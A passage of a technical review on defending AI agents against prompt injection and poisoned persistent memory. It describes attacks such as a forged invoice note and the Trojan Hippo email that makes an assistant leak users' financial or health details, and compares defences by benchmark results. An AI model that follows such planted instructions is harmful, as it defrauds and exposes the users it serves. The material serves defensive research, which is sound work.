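Suppose a model followed its priorities perfectly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training project at OpenAI, define what that would mean. The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go down the list. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, then

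Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In words, the model follows a lower-priority instruction if it is compatible with everything above it and ignores it if it isn't.

In the forged invoice example, the developer's rule is to use the approved payment tool, the user's request is to pay Northfield, and the note in memory gives the attacker's account number as Northfield's. Paying the attacker's account satisfies all three, so the model has no conflict to resolve. A planted preference to copy every invoice to an outside accountant also creates no conflict, unless a higher-priority instruction forbids it.

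The developer could create a conflict by adding a rule that the agent must never use new bank details without the user's confirmation. That would help, but only if the developer thought of it beforehand. For a rule that specific, ordinary code that checks the payment is likely to be more reliable than a written instruction the model might not follow.

### Why not make memory non-executable?

Computers once had a similar problem. Programs and their data share the same physical memory, so an attacker who could write data into a program's memory could sometimes get the processor to run it as code. Modern operating systems deal with this by marking regions of memory as non-executable, so the processor does not run anything stored there.

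Ideally, a model could likewise read an agent's notes without following any instructions in them. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain why this is harder in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. A processor runs instructions in a separate step, where the hardware can check permission. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream and has no such step. Pirch and colleagues conclude that prompt-injection defences do not provide this kind of robust boundary, and recommend provenance labels and policy checks outside the model.

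They also examined four agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. On three of them, a malicious add-on could write directly into the agent's memory (the test didn't apply to IronClaw). Separating the stores gives little protection if an attacker can write to either one.

Marking memory as non-executable doesn't stop a program from reading a wrong number out of it. Similarly, an agent that never follows instructions in its notes could still send money to the forged account if the notes list it.

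### Training and building models to keep data separate

Developers can train a model to respect priorities more reliably. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini, one of the models in the memory experiment. During training, an attacker model wrote a low-priority message meant to make GPT-5 mini break a high-priority rule, tested it, and revised it using the result. Simple code checked whether GPT-5 mini had kept the rule. The rules were easy to follow, such as never using a certain word, so that failures would reflect confusion about priority and not a lack of ability.

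Training raised the model's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and from 44% to 100% on an internal set of prompt injections against agents. The researchers then paid people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model, about 52 compared with 33. It fell to 7.1% when a second check screened the model's answers. Training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat. The tests didn't cover poisoned memory, so it's unclear how much the training would have changed the two-store results.

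Smaller models seem worse at ignoring conflicting instructions in their context. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 95.8 at detecting languages when it had only that instruction, and 4.5 when the context contained a conflicting one. Training raised the score with the conflict to 70.7. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100 to 0.6, and the same training recovered only 15.2.

A more radical option is to change how the model represents text. Before a language model does anything else, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "pay" gets the same numbers whether it appears in the user's request or in a stranger's email, and the model has to infer the difference from context. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give data its own version. They take the numbers in pairs and rotate each pair by 90 degrees, so that

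(a, b) becomes (−b, a)

for every token that the surrounding software marks as data. They then train the model on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks, so that it learns to use the difference. The software assigns the role according to the source of the text, so an attacker can't change it by typing a fake marker.

The researchers measured separation by putting an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A good model carries it out only when it is among the instructions. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with versions that relied on markers and a prompt. Averaged across models, the success rates of attacks hidden in data also fell, from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8% on two sets of attacks, and from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36% on two harder sets. The models were small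 by current standards (7 to 13 billion parameters), and the test conversations had a single turn.

The design gives the model a much clearer signal, but the model still has to learn how to use it. The design differs from non-executable memory because a rotated sentence can still influence the output. If rotation removed all influence, the model couldn't summarise an email.

A user's genuine preferences are supposed to change what the agent does. If the harness marks all of memory as data, a model that separates instructions from data well may ignore those preferences. But if the harness marks preferences as instructions, it does the same for planted ones. It has to distinguish genuine preferences from planted ones before the model reads them, which requires reliable information about where each came from. An embedding can't supply that information.

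### How Claude Code and Codex load their memory

Current coding assistants already keep different kinds of memory in different places. Anthropic describes two kinds in its documentation for Claude Code. CLAUDE.md files contain instructions that people write for a project, a team or themselves. Auto memory contains notes that Claude writes for itself, such as corrections from the user or facts about ongoing work. Claude Code stores these notes in a separate folder for each project.

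The two kinds of memory are stored separately, but both go into the model's context at the start of every session, where the planner reads them. For auto memory, Claude loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of an index file called MEMORY.md, whichever limit comes first, and opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as "context, not enforced configuration", and if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

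Claude Code does take a file's origin into account in one case. A project's instruction file can import other files, and if any are outside the project folder, Claude Code asks the user to approve them first. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people added to a shared project.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, makes a similar division. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins the instruction files it finds from the top of a project down to the current folder, up to 32 KiB by default. Later files override earlier ones because they appear closer to the task, but this works only to the extent that the model follows that order.

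According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can also generate memories from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. The feature is off by default, and OpenAI advises developers to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or the project's own documents, not only in memories.

Both companies also offer controls that don't depend on how the model weighs one passage against another. Codex has a setting that stops it from creating memories from conversations that used web search or outside tools. For Claude Code, Anthropic tells developers who need to block an action to use a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what Claude decides.

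## Is it enough to block untrusted writes, or to block actions after untrusted recall?

A harness can block the agent from saving anything an outsider might have written, or it can let the agent save and recall such text but block certain tool calls afterwards. Neither approach relies on the model's judgement. Both stopped nearly all attacks in the main study that compares them, but both also stop the agent from doing ordinary jobs. The second approach also still lets the planner read whatever the attacker wrote.

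### The Trojan Hippo attack

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied the Trojan Hippo attack on a simulated email assistant that can read and search an inbox and send, reply to and forward messages. The attacker can only email the user. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights but does know the system prompt, memory design and tools, which is fairly realistic for a product that anyone can sign up for and probe.

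The user asks the agent to read new mail. One email contains an instruction about what to do when a sensitive subject comes up, and the memory system saves that instruction. After a hundred unrelated sessions, the user asks for help with money, health, a legal case, taxes or identity documents, and the agent emails the user's message to the attacker. The attack counts as a success only if all the personal details in the user's message reach the attacker.

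The researchers tried this with four memory designs and with a control that had no memory:

- A sliding window keeps the whole conversation history in the model's context and drops the oldest text when space runs out.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) cuts past conversations into 512-character chunks and puts the eight closest matches in front of each request.
- With an explicit list, the agent calls a memory tool when the user asks it to remember something, and the whole list goes into the system prompt.
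- Mem0, a popular open-source memory system, uses a separate model to extract short facts and reconcile them with older ones. It returns the ten best matches.

A program evolved a new attack email for each combination of subject, memory design and defence. In each round, a model wrote eight variants of earlier emails, the program ran the agent on each, and another model scored the results out of 10 and suggested improvements. The search ended at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best email on four cases with wording and personal details that the search had never used. This is a tougher test than most of the filter experiments because the search refined each email against the defence.

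In one respect, the test may favour the attacker. In the published example, the user asks the agent to print the unread emails word for word, so its reply contains the attacker's full text, and Mem0 saves the text from that reply. A summary might omit part of the instruction, as happened in the tool-choice experiment.

### Three rules and their results

The simplest rule is to save only what the user typed. The harness drops the agent's replies because the attacker's text usually reaches memory through them. The researchers didn't apply this rule to the explicit memory list, because an injected instruction could make the agent call the memory tool directly.

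Another rule, a write ban, stops the harness from saving anything more to memory for the rest of the session once the agent calls a tool that reads outside text. Codex has a similar setting that stops it from creating memories after a web search.

Under the label rule, the harness saves the text but labels it as tainted. If the agent recalls a tainted entry in a later session, the harness disables sending.

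These are the attack success rates for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after the 100 harmless sessions:

| Rule | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Save only the user's words | Not tested | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Write ban | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Label rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The differences between memory designs in the top row probably don't mean much. In 20 runs of the sliding-window attack with the harmless sessions shuffled, 14 reached 100% and the rest were much lower.

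Attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded 15% to 85% of the time without a defence and never under any of the three rules. Evolving new attacks against the full GPT-5 would have cost too much, so the researchers reused the emails evolved against GPT-5 mini. With no defence, these worked 70% of the time with RAG and 35% with the sliding window.

Das and colleagues also tried cutting each memory to 80 characters, hoping to separate the trigger from the instruction. This is closer to a filter, and some adaptive attacks still got past it. On Gemini, 30% of attacks succeeded with RAG and 20% with Mem0. On the explicit list, the rate stayed at 85% because the search found shorter attacks.

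### Why did any attacks get past the write limits?

If the first two rules keep the attacker's text out of memory, they should stop every attack, but the published rates correspond to six successes in 140 cases.

One possible explanation is a background rate of leaks unrelated to memory. With no defence, the agent without memory also leaked the user's details in 5% of cases, or one in 20. It had nothing to recall, so it must have picked up the instruction during that session, most likely from the attack email still in the inbox.

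But the breakdown by subject doesn't fit this very well. The control's one success was a health case, but only one of the six leftover successes was about health, while three were about finance, one about a legal case and one about identity. The control's success rate was 0% with either write limit switched on. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on seven other models, and the control had no successes on any of them.

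So the control's 5% doesn't account for the leftover cases, though it doesn't rule out the same route. The program evolved a separate email for each combination, so when nothing can get through memory, the search will favour emails that work in some other way, perhaps by being easy to find when the agent next looks in the inbox. A bug in the write limits could also be responsible. Das and colleagues don't explain these cases. Logs of the six runs would show whether the agent opened the inbox again in the final session.

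### The label rule, step by step

The label rule uses taint tracking, a kind of information flow control in which the mark on untrusted data carries over to whatever the data touches. Here the unit is a whole session. The harness follows four instructions:

1. Start each session as untainted. Change it to tainted when the agent reads the inbox or recalls a tainted entry.
2. Once a session is tainted, keep it tainted until it ends.
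3. Give every entry the label its session has when the agent saves it.
4. In a tainted session, refuse to send, reply to or forward any email.

Suppose that in March the user asks the agent to check for new mail. The session starts untainted and becomes tainted when the agent opens the inbox. The agent's reply includes the attacker's text, and the harness saves the reply as a tainted entry.

In June, after 100 other sessions, the user describes their savings and a loan and asks for advice. The session starts untainted, but the harness's memory search returns the planted entry, which taints the session before the model writes anything. The model follows the entry and tries to email the user's financial details to the attacker. The harness blocks the email because the session is labeled tainted.

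This always works, as a proof by contradiction shows. Suppose an attack succeeded in June. The harness sent the email, so by instruction 4 the June session was untainted. But the model could only have got the planted instruction by recalling the entry. The agent saved that entry after reading the inbox, so instructions 1 to 3 make the entry tainted, and recalling it taints the session. The session can't be both tainted and untainted, so the attack can't have succeeded.

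This argument does not depend on the model or on how persuasive the attacker's email is, and the proof is the same for all four memory designs.

The proof does require the label to last as long as the memory entry, so the harness has to store the two together. According to *MemLineage (2026)*, Fides, an earlier system that tracks labels while an agent plans, erases them at the end of each run. That wouldn't work here, because the attack happens in a different run.

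Das and colleagues call their result noninterference, but it is weaker than the property defined earlier. Suppose two runs differ only in what an outsider wrote in March. In the first, the saved entry matches questions about savings, and in the second it doesn't. In June the user asks the agent to email a summary of their savings to their spouse. The harness blocks the email in the first run and allows it in the second. The attacker has changed what the agent does, even though nothing leaked. An attacker who only wanted to cause trouble could write an entry that matches as many requests as possible.

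A proof about the rule also doesn't guarantee that the code follows it. When Jiang and colleagues reran the label rule with the model GLM-5, 10% of attacks succeeded on two of the memory designs. They found that searching the inbox didn't update the record that the send check reads, so the harness treated tainted sessions as clean. The logs don't show whether the agent sent those emails because of the planted memory or because it read the instruction in the inbox.

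### What the agent can no longer do

Das and colleagues measured usefulness on seven types of ordinary task, with no attack under way. These are the success rates for Gemini with RAG:

| Task | No rule | User's words only | Write ban | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact the user gave | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall a fact after about a million tokens of other text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
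| Recall the agent's own earlier suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session in which it read email | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reply to an email with words the user supplies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using facts from a session in which it read email | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply by combining an email with facts from earlier sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
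| Arithmetic mean | 99% | 89% | 71% | 71% |
| Harmonic mean | 99% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Each rule breaks something that people would expect to work. An agent that saves only the user's words will probably forget which plant it recommended for the garden last week. (The agent without memory scored 15% on this task, so some of the 25% may be lucky guesses.) Under the write ban, the agent won't remember a budget that the user mentions while going through email, even though the user is trusted. Under the label rule, the agent can't reply to a meeting invitation after opening it, even if the user dictates the reply.

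The write ban and the label rule have the same arithmetic mean, (95 + 4 × 100) / 7 ≈ 71%, although they break different tasks. An arithmetic mean also lets good results hide a complete failure. The harmonic mean is much less forgiving. For success rates x₁ to x₇, it is

H = 7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇)

A low rate has a large reciprocal, which dominates the sum. If an agent succeeds 100% of the time on six types of task and 1% on the seventh, its arithmetic mean is 86% but its harmonic mean is 6.6%. H approaches zero as the lowest rate does, so the researchers score H as zero whenever one type of task becomes impossible.

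So an agent with a harmonic mean of zero can still be useful, and the defence isn't always the cause of the zero. The sliding window scores zero even with no defence, because the old facts have dropped out of the window by the time the user asks for them. The harmonic mean can also exaggerate modest differences. Saving only the user's words gives RAG a harmonic mean of 70% with Gemini and 0% with GPT-5 mini, but the arithmetic means are 89% and 84%. Most of the gap comes from one task, where Gemini scored 25% and GPT-5 mini scored 0%.

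A developer would do better to weight the tasks by how often users need them. There is no public data on how people use email assistants with memory, so Das and colleagues made up three plausible sets of weights. Applying two of them to the RAG figures gives different rankings. For users who mostly want the agent to remember things, the write ban scores 91.1%, the label rule 90.1% and saving only the user's words 86.5%. For those who mostly want help with email, saving only the user's words scores 89.5%, and the other two each score 72.3%.

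The label rule forbids the agent from reading the inbox and then sending a reply, which it has to do to combine an email with facts from earlier sessions. Das and colleagues expected the rule to block this task, but the agent succeeded every time. The bug that Jiang and colleagues found would explain this if the agent was finding the emails by searching. If the rule had blocked the task, the arithmetic mean of the success rates would have been 56%, so a correctly enforced label rule probably reduces task success more than the published figures suggest.

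The rule may also become more restrictive with use. In a tainted session, even a remark by the user is saved as tainted. Recalling it later taints that session too, along with everything the agent saves in it. With the explicit list or the sliding window, the harness doesn't search for relevant entries, so as written the rule would let a single tainted entry disable sending in every later session until someone removed it or it dropped out of the window. An assistant that opens the inbox every morning could end up with very little memory that it can recall without losing the ability to send email.

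Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off in *AgentKernel*, their design for an agent operating system. Tainting the whole session catches every outside influence but makes most memories unusable. Labelling each memory by its own sources keeps more of them usable, but the harness then has to work out which parts of a session came from whom, and an attacker can write text that makes those parts hard to tell apart.

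### The planner still reads the poisoned entry

The label rule is an action gate based on memory labels, and it doesn't isolate the planner. In the June session, the model had the attacker's text in its context and followed it, and only the refused tool call prevented a leak. The planted text could still have changed the financial advice, or the choice and order of any tools that the rule doesn't block. Most of the attacks in the tool-choice experiment would get past a rule that covers only email.

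Louck's defence has the same limit. It requires independent confirmation or the user's approval before untrusted memory can cause a consequential action, but it lets that memory inform answers. Louck describes the resulting bias as "mitigated, not eliminated".

Suppose the firm that uses Northfield Paper adopted the label rule and added its payment tool to the list of blocked actions. In April the harness would find the forged bank details, mark the session as tainted and block the payment. But the genuine invoice also arrived by email, so reading it would have tainted the session too, and the agent couldn't pay any emailed invoice.

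The user might then ask which account to pay. The agent would read the March note and give the attacker's account number, which the harness's rule allows. The user could then make the transfer on the bank's own website.

The write limits work better here. They would have kept the note out of memory, so the agent would have had no false account number to pass on in April. They don't protect the March session, when the agent reads the forged invoice directly. Saving only the user's words also wouldn't stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because their text counts as the user's.

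## What changes if the planner never reads untrusted memory?

Under the label rule, the planner reads the attacker's text and may try to follow it, and the harness then blocks the harmful tool call. Planner isolation keeps the text out of the planner's context. The approach began with agents that do a single task and keep no memory afterwards, and most of the evidence comes from them. In published tests it stops nearly all attacks. But a planner that can't read an email also can't use its contents to decide what to do next, so the strictest designs do badly on open-ended tasks. PerMIT, a design from 2026, applies isolation to memory that lasts between sessions.

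### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and acts as the planner, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

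1. The planner asks for the email and gives the result a name, VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a request to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The planner tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The planner uses the names to refer to the email and the summary but sees neither, because a model that has read malicious text may repeat it. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories and the controller can pass on the choice after checking that it is on the list.

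This proposal came without an experiment, and Willison called it "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. It also treats whatever the user enters as trusted, so an attacker can still try to trick the user into pasting in malicious text.

### CaMeL turns the plan into a program

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind identified another flaw when they published a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and text planted in them can make it return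 the attacker's address instead. The planner then passes the handle along without reading the address. The forged Northfield account could get through an isolated planner in the same way.

CaMeL combines planner isolation with an action gate. Its planner receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program calls tools and uses the quarantined model to extract information from their results. The quarantined model returns a value in a format that the program specifies, such as an email address. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which others. Before each tool call, it checks that record against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses, and this address came from the meeting notes, the interpreter can require the user's approval for the call.

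Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, tested CaMeL as a competitor to their own design. They used GPT-4o-mini and AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 30.66% against an agent with no defence. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29.97% of the tasks, while the undefended agent completed 63.54%. CaMeL also used about seven times as many tokens.

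Other researchers describe CaMeL's results on AgentDojo as much better than this. The choice of model may explain a good part of the loss, because GPT-4o-mini is small and CaMeL's planner has to write a working program without seeing the data it will run on.

### Why a plan made in advance is safe

As before, let T be everything trusted and u the untrusted content. If the planner finishes its plan before any untrusted content arrives, the plan depends on T alone. Call it π(T). For any two versions of the untrusted content, u and u′,

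plan(T, u) = π(T) = plan(T, u′)

If the planner never reads untrusted memory, that memory can't affect which tools the agent calls or in what order, a property called noninterference. This doesn't depend on how well the model resists injected instructions, because the planner makes those choices before the attacker's text arrives. The text can still affect the values passed to the tools, so CaMeL also tracks where those values came from.

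The same equation explains what goes wrong on some legitimate tasks. If no untrusted text can change the plan, then a genuine email can't change it either. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make this precise. Let D be the set of all the states the agent's data might be in, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task when the data are in state d. A task is data independent if

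⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

In words, at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Otherwise the task is data dependent.

The task "Pay the latest Northfield invoice" is data independent if the planner can use handles, because the agent can find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the account and make the payment whatever the invoice contains. "Go through my email and deal with anything urgent" is data dependent. One email might call for a meeting and another for a refund, and no single sequence of tool calls handles both.

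### Fides lets the planner choose what to read

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides to handle some data-dependent tasks. Its harness labels each field of a tool result and hides only the untrusted fields from the planner. For example, the planner might see an email's arrival time, but handles in place of its subject and body. Just before a tool call, the harness replaces any handles in the arguments with the values they stand for.

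When the planner needs to know more, it can open a handle and read the contents, but the harness then treats the planner's whole context as untrusted and blocks tool calls that the policy reserves for trusted contexts. Alternatively, the planner can have the quarantined model answer a narrow question. For example, if the task is to add a meeting to the calendar when someone has requested one, the planner asks whether anyone has and reads only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar tool by handle. The policy can permit this because a yes or no leaves little room for an injected instruction, though an attacker can still influence the answer.

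Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack column shows the number of successful attacks after they checked the benchmark's results by hand. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
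| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Planner that can never open a handle | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| Fides without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Every attack failed against the planner that could never open a handle, even without policy checks. Fides needed the checks because its planner could open a handle, read the attacker's instruction and continue planning. With the checks on, Fides completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks and 84% for an ordinary agent with none. When Costa and colleagues switched to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, mainly because o1 was better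 at using handles.

Three attacks succeeded against Fides with policy checks under AgentDojo's own scoring. Costa and colleagues reported zero after excluding cases such as messages that the policy allowed and attacks that changed some text without changing the plan. Their policies also didn't require the arguments of a tool call to be trusted, so a trusted decision to pay Northfield could presumably still have sent the money to a forged account.

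Many of the failed tasks require behavior that the policy is meant to prevent. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In another task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

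### AgentSys passes some text to the planner

AgentSys, proposed by Wen and colleagues, gives up strict isolation so that the planner can revise its plan. AgentSys manages the agent's context during one task, not memory saved between sessions.

Before each tool call in AgentSys, the planner declares which fields it wants back and their types, for example a name and an email address, both text. A separate worker model reads the raw result and returns those fields. The planner reads the values, decides what to do next, and writes the values into later tool calls itself, so AgentSys doesn't need handles.

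Unlike a quarantined model, a worker can also call tools. If a call could change something, for example by sending a message, another model first checks it against the user's request. That model sees the request and a list of tool calls but no raw results. If it rejects the call, AgentSys strips anything that looks like an instruction from the raw result, and the worker tries again.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, 0.78% of attacks succeeded when isolation, checking and stripping were all in place, and the agent completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than with no defence. Most of the protection came from isolation, which keeps raw results away from the planner. With isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 56.10% of tasks. With checking and stripping but no isolation, 8.62% of attacks succeeded.

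Wen and colleagues also measured how the timing of an injection affects its success. In tasks that took four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.53% of the time if the malicious text came with the first result, but only 5.88% if it came with the third. They attribute the difference to the model rereading the text at every later step. If they are right, an injected instruction in persistent memory should succeed even more often, because the harness can show it to the planner before the task begins.

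But the planner in AgentSys does read some untrusted text. The harness checks that a worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but a field labelled "name" can contain a sentence from an attacker and still pass. Attacks written to exploit these fields succeeded 1.43% of the time. When an attacker model refined them automatically, the rate was 2.06% overall and 6.94% on the banking tasks. These rates are low, but AgentSys relies on the planner ignoring injected instructions that pass the check, whereas CaMeL's planner never sees them.

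### How serious is the loss of usefulness?

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result for strict isolation. Li, Wen and colleagues argue that AgentDojo overstates how well fixed-plan designs perform, because by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require replanning. (Costa and colleagues' percentages work out at 20 data-dependent tasks, so the count depends on the definition.) AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks in shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. Each one requires the agent to change its plan partway through and includes a genuine third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first.

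CaMeL completed none of these tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison. No attacks succeeded against it either, but an agent that never finishes a task isn't much of a test of security. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, the results for some of the other defences were:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 37.80% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
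| DRIFT, which starts from a plan but lets a checking model approve changes | 30.00% | 0.83% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 0% | 0.85% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model | 55.00% | 27.61% |

The filter did as badly as CaMeL, apparently because it couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

CaMeL's zero doesn't show that isolation fails in general. Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan can't complete, so the result shows that CaMeL fails on such tasks but not how often users ask for them. The researchers also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because they kept stopping to ask. This may have put CaMeL at a further disadvantage, since it relies on the user to approve values that its policies don't trust. Several members of the team also built DRIFT and AgentSys, which compete with CaMeL. Even so, the basic problem looks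 real, because a stronger planner would write better programs but still couldn't know which steps an unread email will require.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a Microsoft paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, answer the more general complaint that these defences cost too much usefulness. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Researchers score a defended agent on what it completes with no human help. They compare it with an undefended agent that in real use would stop and ask for approval before every important action. A fairer measure counts the interruptions. For n tasks, let vᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person's approval during task i. Then

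TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without interrupting anyone.

Prudentia is a version of Fides whose planner is given the security policies. Before opening a handle, the planner has to state why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse an email before reading it, which keeps its context trusted. If an email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions.

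On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every important action completed 24.3% of tasks without an interruption, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides across completed tasks (19.2 against 36.8). With unlimited approvals, it completed slightly fewer tasks than Fides (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded, but both kinds of task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, are data independent.

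This shows that isolation can reduce the work of supervising an agent. It doesn't refute the AgentDyn result, because Kolluri and colleagues didn't test Prudentia on tasks like those. They also assume that the user always spots an attack. Once a user endorses an email, the planner reads all of it, including anything malicious that the user missed.

### PerMIT extends isolation to persistent memory

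A design for a single task can discard its labels when the task ends. With persistent memory, the harness has to keep untrusted text, and any summaries of it, away from the planner even months after the text arrived. In PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues do this by restricting the planner to seven memory operations and fixing what each one can return.

| Operation | What it does | What the planner receives |
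|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves a note that the planner composed | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Looks up an entry by its identifier | The exact text if the entry is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Has the quarantined model search untrusted memory for a value | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the quarantined model write a summary in a set format | A handle |
| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
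| Confirm | Asks for approval to use an exact value with a named tool | The decision, and after approval a copy it can read |
| Evict | Deletes an entry | An acknowledgement |

Text the user types is trusted. Anything the user pastes in is untrusted, and so is everything that comes from a tool, including error messages. A summary of untrusted entries is untrusted too. The harness never changes the label on an existing entry. When someone approves a value, the harness makes a new, confirmed copy and leaves the original unchanged.

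Recall returns the same kind of handle for an untrusted entry as for one that doesn't exist, and Fill returns a handle even when the search finds nothing. If the planner could tell whether an untrusted entry existed or a search had found anything, an attacker could influence it just by adding an entry. For the same reason, a handle's name depends only on the planner's sequence of operations, not on what the handle contains.

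The quarantined model searches by writing code, so it can search a store too big to fit in its context. It has to copy values word for word and cite the entry each came from. The harness checks that the format is correct and that the cited entry exists. If either check fails, the harness treats the search as having found nothing.

For tools that PerMIT classifies as sensitive, such as payments, the planner can directly enter a value only if the user typed it or has already approved it for that tool. Using a handle always triggers a confirmation request, even if the value behind it matches a trusted one. The planner can read its own notes, but they don't let it skip confirmation.

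### The forged invoice under PerMIT

In March the user types a request to go through the week's invoices. The planner calls the email tool and receives an acknowledgement, while the harness stores the emails as untrusted entries. The planner uses crystallize to save a summary of supplier details. The quarantined model reads the forged invoice and includes Northfield's supposed new account number in the summary. The summary goes into memory as untrusted, and the planner gets a handle to it.

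In April, the user types "Pay today's Northfield invoice". The planner fetches the new email, again without seeing it. It uses fill to find the amount due and then Northfield's account number, and receives two handles. It passes both to the payment tool.

The harness pauses the call and shows the user the exact amount and account number, where they came from, and a warning that nobody has verified the source. If the user refuses, no money moves and the planner receives only the refusal. If the user approves, the firm pays the attacker, and the harness keeps a confirmed copy of the account number, which the planner can use for later payments without further approval.

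The outcome would probably be different if the user had typed in Northfield's real account number earlier. PerMIT has a separate search that covers only trusted entries. A planner that used this search first would find the real number and not need the forged one.

In every version, the planner behaves the same way before the confirmation request as it would have with a genuine invoice. The forged email can't make the planner call a different tool or pay a different supplier, but the attacker can still show the user a false number.

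PerMIT's planner can change its plan as it goes, which CaMeL's can't, but it can act only on trusted or confirmed information. To deal with anything urgent in the inbox, it would have to ask the user to release the relevant text. So the data-dependent tasks become possible, but the user has to answer more questions. On the Trojan Hippo benchmark, no attacks succeeded when a language model answered those questions in the user's place.

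### Two guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this interface. The first, Action Integrity, concerns the values that reach sensitive tools. Let Typed be the set of exact values that the user has typed, and let Approved be the set of pairs (v, t) where the user has approved the exact value v for tool t. Then for every sensitive call t(v₁, …, vₙ) and every argument vᵢ,

vᵢ ∈ Typed or (vᵢ, t) ∈ Approved

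Under the theorem, a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or approved it for that tool, before or during the call. The approval covers a value and a tool but not a purpose. If the user approves an account number for a Northfield payment, the agent could still use it to pay someone else without violating the theorem.

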